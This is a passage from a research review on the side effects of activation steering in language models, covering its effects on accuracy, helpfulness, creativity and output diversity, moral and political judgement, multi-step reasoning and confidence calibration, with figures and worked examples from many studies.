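| 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |

Accuracy was about 20 points lower with steering than with prompting in the smaller model and 13 points lower in the larger one. Compared with the unsteered models, steering lowered accuracy by 18 and 12 points. Prompting also did better in the broader comparison by Yang and colleagues, but in this test the two methods did not change behaviour by the same amount. In the 70B model the prompt barely changed the behaviour score, so it had little opportunity to reduce accuracy. A fairer test would compare accuracy at equal behaviour scores.

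The 14 steered behaviours did not include honesty or refusal, so these results provide little evidence about honesty steering. Ten were ordinary styles such as formal, concise or diplomatic, and the four that Sprejer and colleagues class as relevant to safety were being persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading. The results do show that losses can vary greatly with the behaviour. In the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards "educational and accessible" answers cut it to 24.7%, about what guessing would give on a four-option test.

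Some of the lost accuracy may come from broken formatting, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. But those responses were usually incoherent too, so they would hardly have helped a user. The more important limitation is that Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, which may have been too high.

Anthropic had looked for a safe range of strengths two years earlier, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, held up best between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Surprisingly, the same range worked for all 29 features. These numbers depend on how Anthropic scaled its features, so a strength of 5 in another model or method could leave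 accuracy intact or severely reduce it.

Steering within this range still had effects that the knowledge tests didn't reveal. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a measure of age bias by 13%. The researchers acknowledged that multiple-choice tests measure only narrow aspects of performance, and suggested assessing helpfulness by having people compare answers from steered models. The tests therefore show only that Claude kept its knowledge within this range, and users might still notice a decline in parts of it.

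### Steering for helpfulness directly

Ong and colleagues name helpfulness as a behaviour that steering can strengthen, and a few studies have raised scores by steering for helpfulness or something close to it. These gains show that steering can make a model more useful, but they do not show that improvements in honesty or harmlessness carry over to helpfulness, because the researchers were steering for better answers.

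*Steering Externalities* (2026), for example, reports that steering towards compliance raised the length-corrected win rates of all three models tested on 100 ordinary instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 0.31% to 4.67%, which is still very low. The most likely explanation is that the model now attempted questions it used to refuse, since compliance steering also reduced refusals of harmless requests and the correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

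*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to helpfulness in the sense of meeting a particular user's needs. The method uses past conversations in which the user asked for changes, such as a shorter answer or a missing derivation. For each conversation, it subtracts the activations for the model's first response from those for a response given after feedback. Averaging these differences over a user's conversations should cancel out the topics and leave the kind of change that the user keeps requesting. The method then adds this average to the model's activations when the user asks something new.

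Wang and colleagues tested user-specific steering vectors with 40 simulated users, each a language model playing a person from a public LinkedIn profile. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, saw the profile and judged pairs of answers on new topics without knowing which was steered. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, scores based on head-to-head wins. Qwen3-8B's average rating rose from 1364 without steering to 1605 at the best setting, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 1342 to 1592. On the usual Elo scale, gaps of this size correspond to winning about 80% of comparisons. Vectors from other users and vectors with the sign reversed did worse, so the gain didn't come simply from disturbing the activations.

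This is the best evidence that steering can raise helpfulness, but no real user took part. A model predicted each person's preferences from a professional biography that didn't mention what they wanted in an answer. If the simulated user and the judge share a stereotype of accountants, for example, steered answers could score well even if real accountants would dislike them. Wang and colleagues also tested steering on PrefEval, which has a clearer target because the user states a preference, then asks a related question after a long unrelated dialogue. Steering raised the share of Qwen3-8B's written answers that respected the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%, a smaller gain than in the biography test.

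Steering gains may not carry over from one task to another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied 36 vectors, made from prompts designed to bring out a style, to summarising text and writing emails. The styles became significantly weaker in both tasks. Combining up to four vectors at once, as one might for a user who wants short, formal and cautious emails, weakened the styles further and made the text less coherent. None of the combination methods the study compared avoided this trade-off.

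## Effects on creativity

A creative answer is both new and useful, so neither a random string of words nor a standard recipe for tomato soup qualifies. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking that contribute to creative work. Divergent thinking produces many different ideas, such as twenty uses for a brick. Convergent thinking finds one solution that meets every requirement, such as an ending that explains all the clues in a detective story.

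Steering could also reduce the variety of a model's answers without making any single answer less original. Suppose a steered model, asked for a short story, writes about a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from a ship that sank a century ago. A reader who sees only this story might rate it highly. But if forty out of fifty people who make the same request get the lighthouse keeper, the model has become a poor source of ideas, and a judge who rates stories one at a time would miss the problem. Researchers call this tendency to repeat a few answers mode collapse, and chat models already show it without steering.

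### Tests of divergent thinking

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that differ as much as possible in meaning. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, used it to compare ways of making models more creative. The test represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, learned from how the word occurs in a large body of text, and keeps the first seven valid words. The score is 100 times the average distance between pairs of words:

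DAT = 100 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

For example, three words form three pairs. If their cosine similarities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The distances average 0.8, so the score is 80. In a reference sample of 9,297 people, the mean score was 78.26 and the standard deviation was 6.73, which would put a score of 80 at about the 60th percentile.

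The DAT is inexpensive to run and needs no judge, but it doesn't measure usefulness, because a list of unrelated nouns has little practical use. It also scores each list separately, so a model could give everyone the same ten words and get a high score every time.

Two other tests are closer to real creative work. In the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), the model suggests unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick, a paperclip or a fork, and people rate each use for originality, surprise and utility. In the Task Task, the model invents a game-show challenge, and people rate it for creativity and originality. One sample challenge in the prompt is to throw a teabag into a mug from as far away as possible.

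### Steering towards creativity

In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024) built a creativity vector for Llama 3 8B from 500 story prompts and duller versions of them written by GPT-4o. In one pair, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo in the original but delivers it without incident in the duller version. The researchers steered the model as it responded to dull prompts. Llama models rated nearly all the stories, steered or not, about 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. In direct comparisons, which were more sensitive, a human annotator and Llama 3 70B usually picked the steered story as more creative, with agreement above 70%.

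Many of the paired prompts differ in how eventful their plots are, so the vector may partly encode eventful plots. In one printed example, the steered model starts narrating a story, while the unsteered model only asks the user about the premise. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing fiction instead of discussing it. Schapiro and colleagues point out that the study used only one model, one task and one human annotator.

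Creative forms can also be hard to steer towards. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, the vectors for rhyme and for screenplay format were among the ten least effective in both models tested.

Schapiro and colleagues ran a much larger test on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared activation steering with their own method, which edits the weights. They roughly estimate each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it acts on and summing the results over a set of prompts. They do this for creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and for plain ones such as "Be precise". They then enlarge the weights that rank among the most important for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones. With a scaling factor of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.55.

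The mean-difference vector for activation steering was built from answers to the Divergent Association Task (DAT) itself. It was the average activation for each model's highest-scoring quarter of answers minus the average for its lowest-scoring quarter. On the DAT, steering with this vector worked almost as well as weight editing. The average percentile among humans was 93.9 with activation steering, 94.1 with weight editing and 87.9 with prompting. A steering vector built from the creative and plain prompts, without scored answers, reached only 87.8.

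The researchers then recruited 720 people, 30 for each combination of model, task and method, to rate answers to the AUT and the Task Task. Each person rated five answers from the original model and five from the modified one, without knowing which were which. Because people use the scale differently, the researchers standardised each person's ratings. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

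Weight editing raised originality on the AUT by 0.36 and surprise by 0.43, averaged over the six models. On the Task Task, it raised originality by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24. The 0.36 gain is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer from the edited model would be rated more original than one from the unedited model about 60% of the time. Activation steering produced no reliable improvement on either task.

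Although the researchers were steering for divergent thinking, a large gain on one test of it did not carry over to two others. A gain on an honesty test therefore seems less likely to carry over to creative writing, which is much further from what the vector was built to change.

However, activation steering might still be able to make open-ended answers more original. A vector built from highly rated uses for a brick might do better on the AUT than one built from word lists. Schapiro and colleagues also tested only a standard form of steering. People rated only 20 answers of each kind per model and task, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the results.

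### Novelty at the expense of usefulness

Weight editing made the AUT answers shown to raters more original but less useful. In the original models' answers, utility was already negatively correlated with originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64). One of the edited model's best-rated ideas was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found it very original and surprising, but gave it a below-average utility score.

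To check whether the edited models had improved overall, Schapiro and colleagues considered originality, surprise and utility together. They measured the share of possible rating combinations that at least one answer matched or beat on all three. This share was 15.2% larger for the edited models than for the originals, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The AUT results therefore show more novelty, but not clearly more creativity if creativity also requires usefulness. The higher creativity ratings on the Task Task are better evidence of greater creativity, since raters could weigh novelty and usefulness for themselves.

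Editing the weights also damaged factual knowledge, lowering accuracy on 500 MMLU questions by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The researchers tried to prevent this by sparing any weight that was important for a sample of 20 MMLU questions, which cut the number of edited weights by about half. DAT scores rose by another 1.3 percentile points, but MMLU accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights support divergent thinking and factual reasoning, but acknowledge that their method of identifying important weights may explain the result. They did not run this test with activation steering, which could harm factual knowledge more or less than weight editing did.

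### Repetition across many answers

Schapiro and colleagues also measured mode collapse. On the DAT, each original model's ten favourite words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were favourites in all three model families. On the other two tests, the researchers converted each answer to a vector and measured how similar the vectors were. Both methods reduced repetition:

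| Measure | Activation steering | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of DAT words from the model's ten favourites (25.5% originally) | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Similarity among one model's answers, AUT | −6.6% | −2.4% |
| Similarity among one model's answers, Task Task | −3.0% | −5.5% |
| Similarity between different models' answers, AUT | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Similarity between different models' answers, Task Task | −2.5% | −6.3% |

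On the AUT, activation steering produced more varied answers than weight editing, but raters did not reliably find its individual answers more original. Diversity and originality can therefore change separately, and a study has to measure both.

Steering towards other behaviours can have the opposite effect on diversity. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. They wanted varied examples of bad answers for training detectors, because a detector trained on near-identical examples may miss faults that look different. They measured the variety of vocabulary within each answer and how much a compression program could shrink the whole set of answers, since a set with more repeated phrases shrinks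 more.

As steering strength increased, diversity across the set fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, with correlations as strong as −0.93. Variety within individual answers changed less, and hardly at all for toxicity and unfaithfulness. The lighthouse example has the same pattern, with texts that each look varied enough but resemble one another. The correlations measure how consistently diversity fell, not how far. Coherence also fell with stronger steering, so some of the repetition may just be a result of incoherent text.

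The researchers then replaced the real examples of bad answers in each training set with steered ones, trained a detector, and compared it with one trained on answers produced by prompting. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat prompting: 29 of the 112 that steered at every layer and 12 of the 24 that steered at a single layer. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random bad answer higher than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

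| Fault | Real examples | Prompted examples | Best all-layer steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The steering column shows the best of 28 runs for each fault, while the prompting column shows a single run, so the tiny difference for hallucination means little. How strongly the steered answers displayed the fault was a poor predictor of detector quality. For unfaithfulness, stronger expression was associated with worse detectors (correlation −0.57). A combined score for expression and coherence had almost no relation to detector quality (−0.05), and adding diversity raised the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure. The improvement is small, but it supports checking diversity when choosing a steering strength.

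Strong steering may make answers more alike, because adding the same large vector to different activations makes them point in similar directions. Suppose two answers have perpendicular activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and steering adds (3, 3) to both. They become (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are as far apart as before but have a cosine similarity of 0.96, up from 0. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before using them, so later layers may process the two much more similarly.

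Steering does not always make output less diverse. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used steering to generate text in languages with little training data. When the prompt contained no examples, steering generally made the output more diverse, particularly in smaller models. But steering towards quality at deeper layers sometimes reduced diversity, notably in Gemma-2-27B.

Researchers can also steer for diversity directly. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates several answers at once and pushes their activations apart at every token. Each answer gets its own steering vector, perpendicular to the others and equal in length. The method looks for vectors that maximise the volume spanned by the steered activations.

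With two answers and two numbers per activation, this volume is the area of a parallelogram. Activations of (3, 0) and (3, 1) give an area of 3 × 1 − 0 × 3 = 3. Adding (0, −1) to the first and (1, 0) to the second gives (3, −1) and (4, 1), which raises the area to 7. In writing software test cases and generating scientific ideas, the method produced more diverse answers than ordinary random sampling without lowering their quality. A fixed honesty vector does not steer answers apart like this, because it pushes them all in the same direction.

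### Reducing false statements

No published study appears to have steered a model towards honesty or harmlessness and then rated its creative work. Two studies come close. Ong and colleagues included creative-writing prompts in their tests of side effects, but they scored how clearly traits such as punchiness appeared, not how good or original the writing was. Herbster and colleagues checked their steered models with MT-Bench, which has a writing category but doesn't score creativity separately.

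The closest evidence on truthfulness comes from methods other than activation steering. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of reducing hallucination. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions to check it, then revises the draft. DoLa adjusts next-token probabilities by subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

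The two creativity benchmarks used were CS4 and NeoCoder. In CS4, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The quality score is the story's coherence multiplied by the share of constraints it satisfies, and the diversity score depends on how many of the two-, three- and four-word sequences are distinct. In NeoCoder, the model must write programs that avoid certain techniques. Its divergent creativity score is the share of a program's techniques that don't appear in any of the benchmark's human solutions.

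Chain of Verification raised story diversity by about 5–8% in two Llama models and 2% in Mistral 7B. DoLa lowered it by about 8% in the smallest Llama model and 2–3% in the other two. On NeoCoder, Chain of Verification usually helped, DoLa usually hurt slightly, and retrieval made little difference. Convergent creativity hardly changed on either benchmark.

Reducing hallucination doesn't seem to harm creativity in itself, since two methods with that aim had opposite effects. The effect depends on how the method works. DoLa is the most like activation steering because it also uses the model's internals during generation. Its losses are therefore some reason for concern, although it doesn't add a vector to the activations. The measures are narrow. A story can contain distinct phrases without being original, and an unusual technique counts towards NeoCoder's divergent score even if the program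 doesn't work. Broader frameworks such as *CreativityPrism* (2025) evaluate creativity across several domains.

### Safety steering, role play and fiction

Honesty steering may be a particular problem for fiction, because novelists have to invent events, write unreliable narrators and create characters who lie. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) argues that the objectives used to train assistants can conflict with these needs, and therefore starts from a model without that training. Honesty steering could cause a similar conflict if the vector suppresses characters' lies as well as lies to the user.

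Harmlessness steering could affect fiction by keeping the model too close to its usual manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a direction that separates a model's activations when it acts as its default assistant from those when it plays other characters. They prevented the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to adopt a dangerous persona. Performance held up on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but they did not test creative writing.

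Some of their other findings suggest that such a test might reveal a loss. The roles least like the assistant included the poet and the bard. Steering a base version of Llama, one without assistant training, towards the assistant end made it describe itself less often with words such as "creative" and "curious", but a model's description of itself is weak evidence about its writing. Strong steering in the opposite direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, which is not necessarily more creative.

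Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, observed the effect on fiction more directly. They steered Gemma-3-4B with individual sparse-autoencoder features and found four that returned the model to its assistant persona during role play and storytelling. With three of them, the model described how it would play the character or write the story, or commented on the task, instead of doing it. The fourth replaced the text with a list of further options. Other features made the writing more vivid and literary. The researchers used strong steering to make the effects easy to see, and these features are not vectors for honesty or refusal, so a milder safety intervention might have no such effect.

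Writers may notice the intervention more with some requests than with others. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, ordinary writing help kept the models within their normal assistant range, so an intervention that acts only outside that range would rarely change anything. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one, were among those that moved the models away from that range.

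## Effects on reasoning and moral or political judgement

"Nuanced reasoning" covers multi-step inference, calibrated uncertainty, and judgement where considerations conflict. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, for example. A good answer to someone asking whether to move an elderly parent into a care home needs all three skills. It adds up several years of costs step by step, is open about how uncertain the parent's future health is, and weighs the parent's wish to stay at home against the risk of a fall.

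The usual tests reach these skills unevenly:

| Test | Multi-step inference | Calibrated uncertainty | Conflicting considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Partly, since many questions test recall | Only if the researcher also records the model's confidence | No |
| GSM8K | Yes, for school arithmetic, if the model writes out its working | Only if the researcher also records the model's confidence | No |
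| Two-option morality questions | Very little | Only if the researcher also records the model's confidence | The final choice only, usually in cases with an agreed answer |

Results also depend on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason in writing before it answers. It solved 77.4% of GSM8K problems with written reasoning and 36.8% without. The difference was much smaller on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions (42.9% against 34.3%). A researcher who asks a steered model for only the answer could therefore miss damage to its multi-step reasoning, because the model does little of that reasoning when it answers directly.

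### Small changes in reasoning, larger ones in judgement

*SteeringSafety*, the benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, provides the widest set of measurements. It tests five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with targets that include hallucination and social bias. Two of the methods remove a mean-difference direction from the activations, and one of these resets that component to its average among the negative examples instead of to zero. The third is contrastive activation addition. The other two add directions along which the example activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

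Their measure of success on the target compares each score after steering, y′, with the score before, y. Both lie between 0 and 1:

effectiveness = average over target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

For the side effects, they take the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average over other datasets of (y′ − y)²)

If steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.70, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.25. If four other scores change by +0.01, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.10, the entanglement is √(0.0106 / 4), or about 0.05. This is higher than the average size of the changes, 0.035, because squaring gives the large loss more weight.

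Squaring also hides whether a score rose or fell, so Siu and colleagues separately calculated how much of the squared change came from losses. The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction of change counts as a loss.

| Area measured | Hallucination steering | Share from losses | Bias steering | Share from losses |
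|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |
| Truthfulness and faithful rewording | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Social behaviour | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% for every steering target. Social behaviour (which includes sycophancy and favouring the developer's own products) and moral judgement (the share of short ethical dilemmas in which the model picks the labelled answer) changed more. Nearly all of the change in moral judgement was for the worse, which is evidence that steering to reduce hallucination does not preserve it. Removing refusal changed social behaviour and moral judgement more than either of these interventions did.

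Siu and colleagues also steered directly towards better moral judgement. Accuracy on the dilemmas rose by up to 21.2% in Llama but hardly at all in Qwen. In Llama, two of the methods that raised accuracy also made the model less likely to contradict a document it had been given, so the benefit carried over to another task. But the same steering made the model more biased and more likely to invent facts when it had no document.

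The political results are harder to interpret. The test asks the model which of two opinions it agrees with, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Depending on the model, hallucination steering moved the answers by as much as 25 percentage points to the right or 28 to the left. Steering models not to contradict a supplied document moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, especially when the researchers did not limit how much steering could disturb ordinary output. Staying faithful to a document is not obviously political, and a researcher who tested only one of these models would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

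However, with the usual limit on disturbance, Llama answered with something other than the two options about 67% of the time, and Gemma about 35%. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead of reading the output. A user who asked Llama the same question might have seen it decline to pick an option both before and after steering. The test also does not measure how fairly a model would present both sides of an issue in an essay.

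*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that deliberately moved models towards a chosen ideology, in several languages, by changing the output of selected attention heads. Since changing activations can shift a model's political leaning, a steering vector built for another purpose could plausibly shift it as a side effect.

### A ten-point loss in school mathematics

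Raj's results on reasoning are less reassuring. Raj applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the seven behaviours from the original Llama 2 work, such as sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering each behaviour both up and down in each model gave 56 combinations.

For each combination, Raj first picked the layer at which steering changed the behaviour most, then looked for the strength α that changed it most without costing too much capability. A strength α was acceptable if

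min over k of Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

Here Lₖ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and ε is the budget of 1, 3 or 5 points. The three protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday event.

Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 raise the average probability of the target answer by 0.04, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15, and the worst lower bounds are −0.8, −2.1, −2.8 and −5.5 points. The rule then selects strength 0.5 under the 1-point budget and 1.5 under both larger budgets. Raj uses the term "behaviour–capability frontier" for the best behavioural gain available under each budget.

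Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still clearly moved as intended and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget. Under the 1-point budget, the rule resulted in no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 kept their behavioural effect but only 9 also stayed within the budget, so 37.5% passed. The pass rate rose to 72.7% (40 of 55) with a 3-point budget and 76.8% (43 of 56) with a 5-point budget.

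The low figure for the strictest budget doesn't prove that steering lowered scores by more than a point. With at most 1,500 questions per benchmark, random variation alone can push the lower end of an interval below −1, as Raj acknowledges. Choosing the strongest setting that just passes also makes some failures on new questions likely.

The settings chosen under the 3-point budget did worse on tests that were not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, rose by 6.63%. Both effects tended to be larger where steering moved the activations further, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for perplexity.

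Only 14 of the 56 settings had a GSM8K loss that was statistically clear on its own. This is weak evidence that the other 42 did no harm, because Raj used just 64 problems, each worth 1.6 points. The average across settings is more informative than any single result, but every setting was tested on the same 64 problems.

Raj also had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, without information about how the answering model had been steered.

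| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or reduce sycophancy, but it could only weaken refusal, not strengthen it. The models hallucinated slightly more in their writing even when Raj steered them away from hallucination. The same vectors, at the same strengths, made the true answer clearly more likely in three of the four models on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, but this improvement did not carry over to the models' writing.

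Nobody compared the ratings with human judgements. Raj also removed 12 of the 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 were from Llama 3.1, which lost 5 of its 24 prompts when steered towards hallucination and 7 of 24 when steered away from refusal. Endless answers are a serious failure for a user, so leaving them out makes steering look better than it was.

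### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Siu and colleagues found changes in reasoning of about 1 point, while Raj found an average loss of 10 points on GSM8K, even though both studies tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, among other methods and models. The studies averaged their results differently, but that can't explain the gap. Siu and colleagues' entanglement score is a root mean square, which is never smaller than the size of the ordinary average, so a 10-point average loss would have produced a score of at least 10.

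The answer format is a more promising explanation. Siu and colleagues told the models to answer multiple-choice questions without explanation and generated only one token. Raj let the models write out their solutions, so steering acted on every token and an early error could make later steps wrong. If steering caused an error in 2% of steps, accuracy on one-step questions would fall by about 2 points. A six-step solution that would otherwise have been right would stay right only 89% of the time (0.98⁶).

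Raj's own data contain the same disagreement. Every setting selected under the 3-point budget lost at most 3 points on ARC-Challenge during selection, and ARC-Challenge is one of the tests Siu and colleagues use to measure reasoning. Many of these settings would therefore have shown little loss in reasoning in *SteeringSafety*, but they lost about 10 points on GSM8K. Differences in models and vectors are thus unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

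Experiments that vary how often steering is applied also point to the answer format as a factor. *ChainSearch* (2026) tests vectors meant to make reasoning more correct on an artificial arithmetic task. Steering before every arithmetic step changed the outcome on more of the 512 problems than steering once did, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the best competing methods collapsed on MMLU when they steered every token, and the model produced fragments of web addresses. Neither experiment used honesty or refusal vectors, but both suggest that the number of steered tokens matters.

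The tasks also differ, since ARC-Challenge and GPQA depend heavily on scientific knowledge, while GSM8K requires a chain of calculations. Some scores in *SteeringSafety* were also too low before steering to fall much further. Llama started at 26.1% on LongBench v2, which asks four-option questions about long documents, so guessing would score about 25%. Neither study gave a steered model the same problems with and without written working, which would be needed to separate the effect of the task from that of the format. Format may not explain everything, since the milder of O'Brien and colleagues' two refusal settings lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score almost as much as its GSM8K score.

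The limits on steering strength probably matter less. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that moved next-token predictions on ordinary instructions away from the unsteered model's by an average KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) above 0.1. That limit permits noticeable changes, since steering that shifts an even split between two tokens to 70:30 gives a divergence of a little under 0.09. Removing the limit often more than doubled entanglement, but even three times the 1.1 points for reasoning would be far below 10. Siu's limit checked only next-token predictions and Raj's checked only choices between given options, so neither could catch errors that build up over a long answer.

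The small sample explains some of the scatter in Raj's results but probably not the average loss of 10 points. A lucky run on 64 problems could inflate one unsteered model's score by several points and make all 14 of its steered settings look worse, but an average loss that large would require similar luck in most of the four models. Most likely, moderate steering does little harm to short answers about science and more harm to written, multi-step solutions. A larger test on GSM8K could still reduce the estimated loss.

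### Models that reason before they answer

Steering toward a goal close to honesty had milder effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests steering meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue in the prompt that points to one of the answers. Accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others, by at most 7 points, and the measure of degenerate reasoning rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on average.

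Accuracy fell most where steering raised acknowledgement most. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, acknowledgement rose by about 0.26 and accuracy fell by 0.07. Steering barely changed acknowledgement in Qwen-3.5 9B on MMLU, so unchanged accuracy there would be little evidence about whether making a model more candid reduces its accuracy.

As on two-choice tests, an average score can hide opposite effects on individual questions. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering meant to improve reasoning corrected some wrong solutions but made some correct ones wrong.

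Steering can also change accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In the experiments on triggering chain-of-thought, steering raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score from 36.8% to 74.8% even though the prompt asked for a direct answer. The average response grew from 66 tokens to 651, so the model evidently began writing out its reasoning. Ong and colleagues found that many vectors make answers more elaborate, which could raise mathematics scores in the same way. Such a gain would be real transfer, but it might disappear if the unsteered model were also allowed to show its working.

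There is little evidence about safety steering in models built to reason at length. *Chain of Risk* (2026) applies it to three such open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and uses two LLM judges to rate the safety of the results on twenty principles. These ratings don't measure whether the reasoning still reaches correct conclusions. Siu and colleagues call reasoning models a natural next step for their benchmark, and Raj tested none.

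### Confidence and missing information

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by the confidence the model reports and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. A model that always reports its overall accuracy would have an error of zero without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Many researchers therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

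Steering can improve both measures when it targets confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), weakening a direction for overconfidence reduced both errors in all six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, moderate steering worked best, and stronger steering stopped helping or made calibration worse again.

Accuracy scores can't replace measurements of calibration. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes steering a model at a position just after its answer, which markedly raised or lowered the confidence it then reported. The answer was already written by that point, so the model's calibration could change a great deal without affecting its accuracy, which is what an MMLU score measures.

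Confidence also affects whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was allowed to abstain, and did so on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. The confident version attempted nearly three times as many questions, so it could easily get more right in total even if many of the extra answers were guesses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much wrong answers harm the user.

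Abstentions make calibration harder to measure. This matters for honesty steering because Li and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaMA say "I have no comment" more often. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) examines fourteen models that were told to report a confidence of 0 after abstaining. The share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%. Some models instead reported values such as 0.95, apparently to express confidence in the decision to abstain.

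Suppose steering leads a model to abstain on 40 of 100 questions, and it reports a confidence of 1 each time. If the researcher marks abstentions as wrong, those 40 add 0.40 to the calibration error, even if the other 60 answers are perfectly calibrated. The remedy in that work is to compute calibration only on substantive answers. Researchers then also have to report the abstention rate, because a model that declines every difficult question is scored only on the easier ones.

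These studies steer confidence directly, but there is hardly any evidence on how steering for honesty or refusal affects calibration. Ong and colleagues measured how much uncertainty their steered models disclosed, but disclosing more uncertainty improves calibration only if the models express it about answers that are likely to be wrong.

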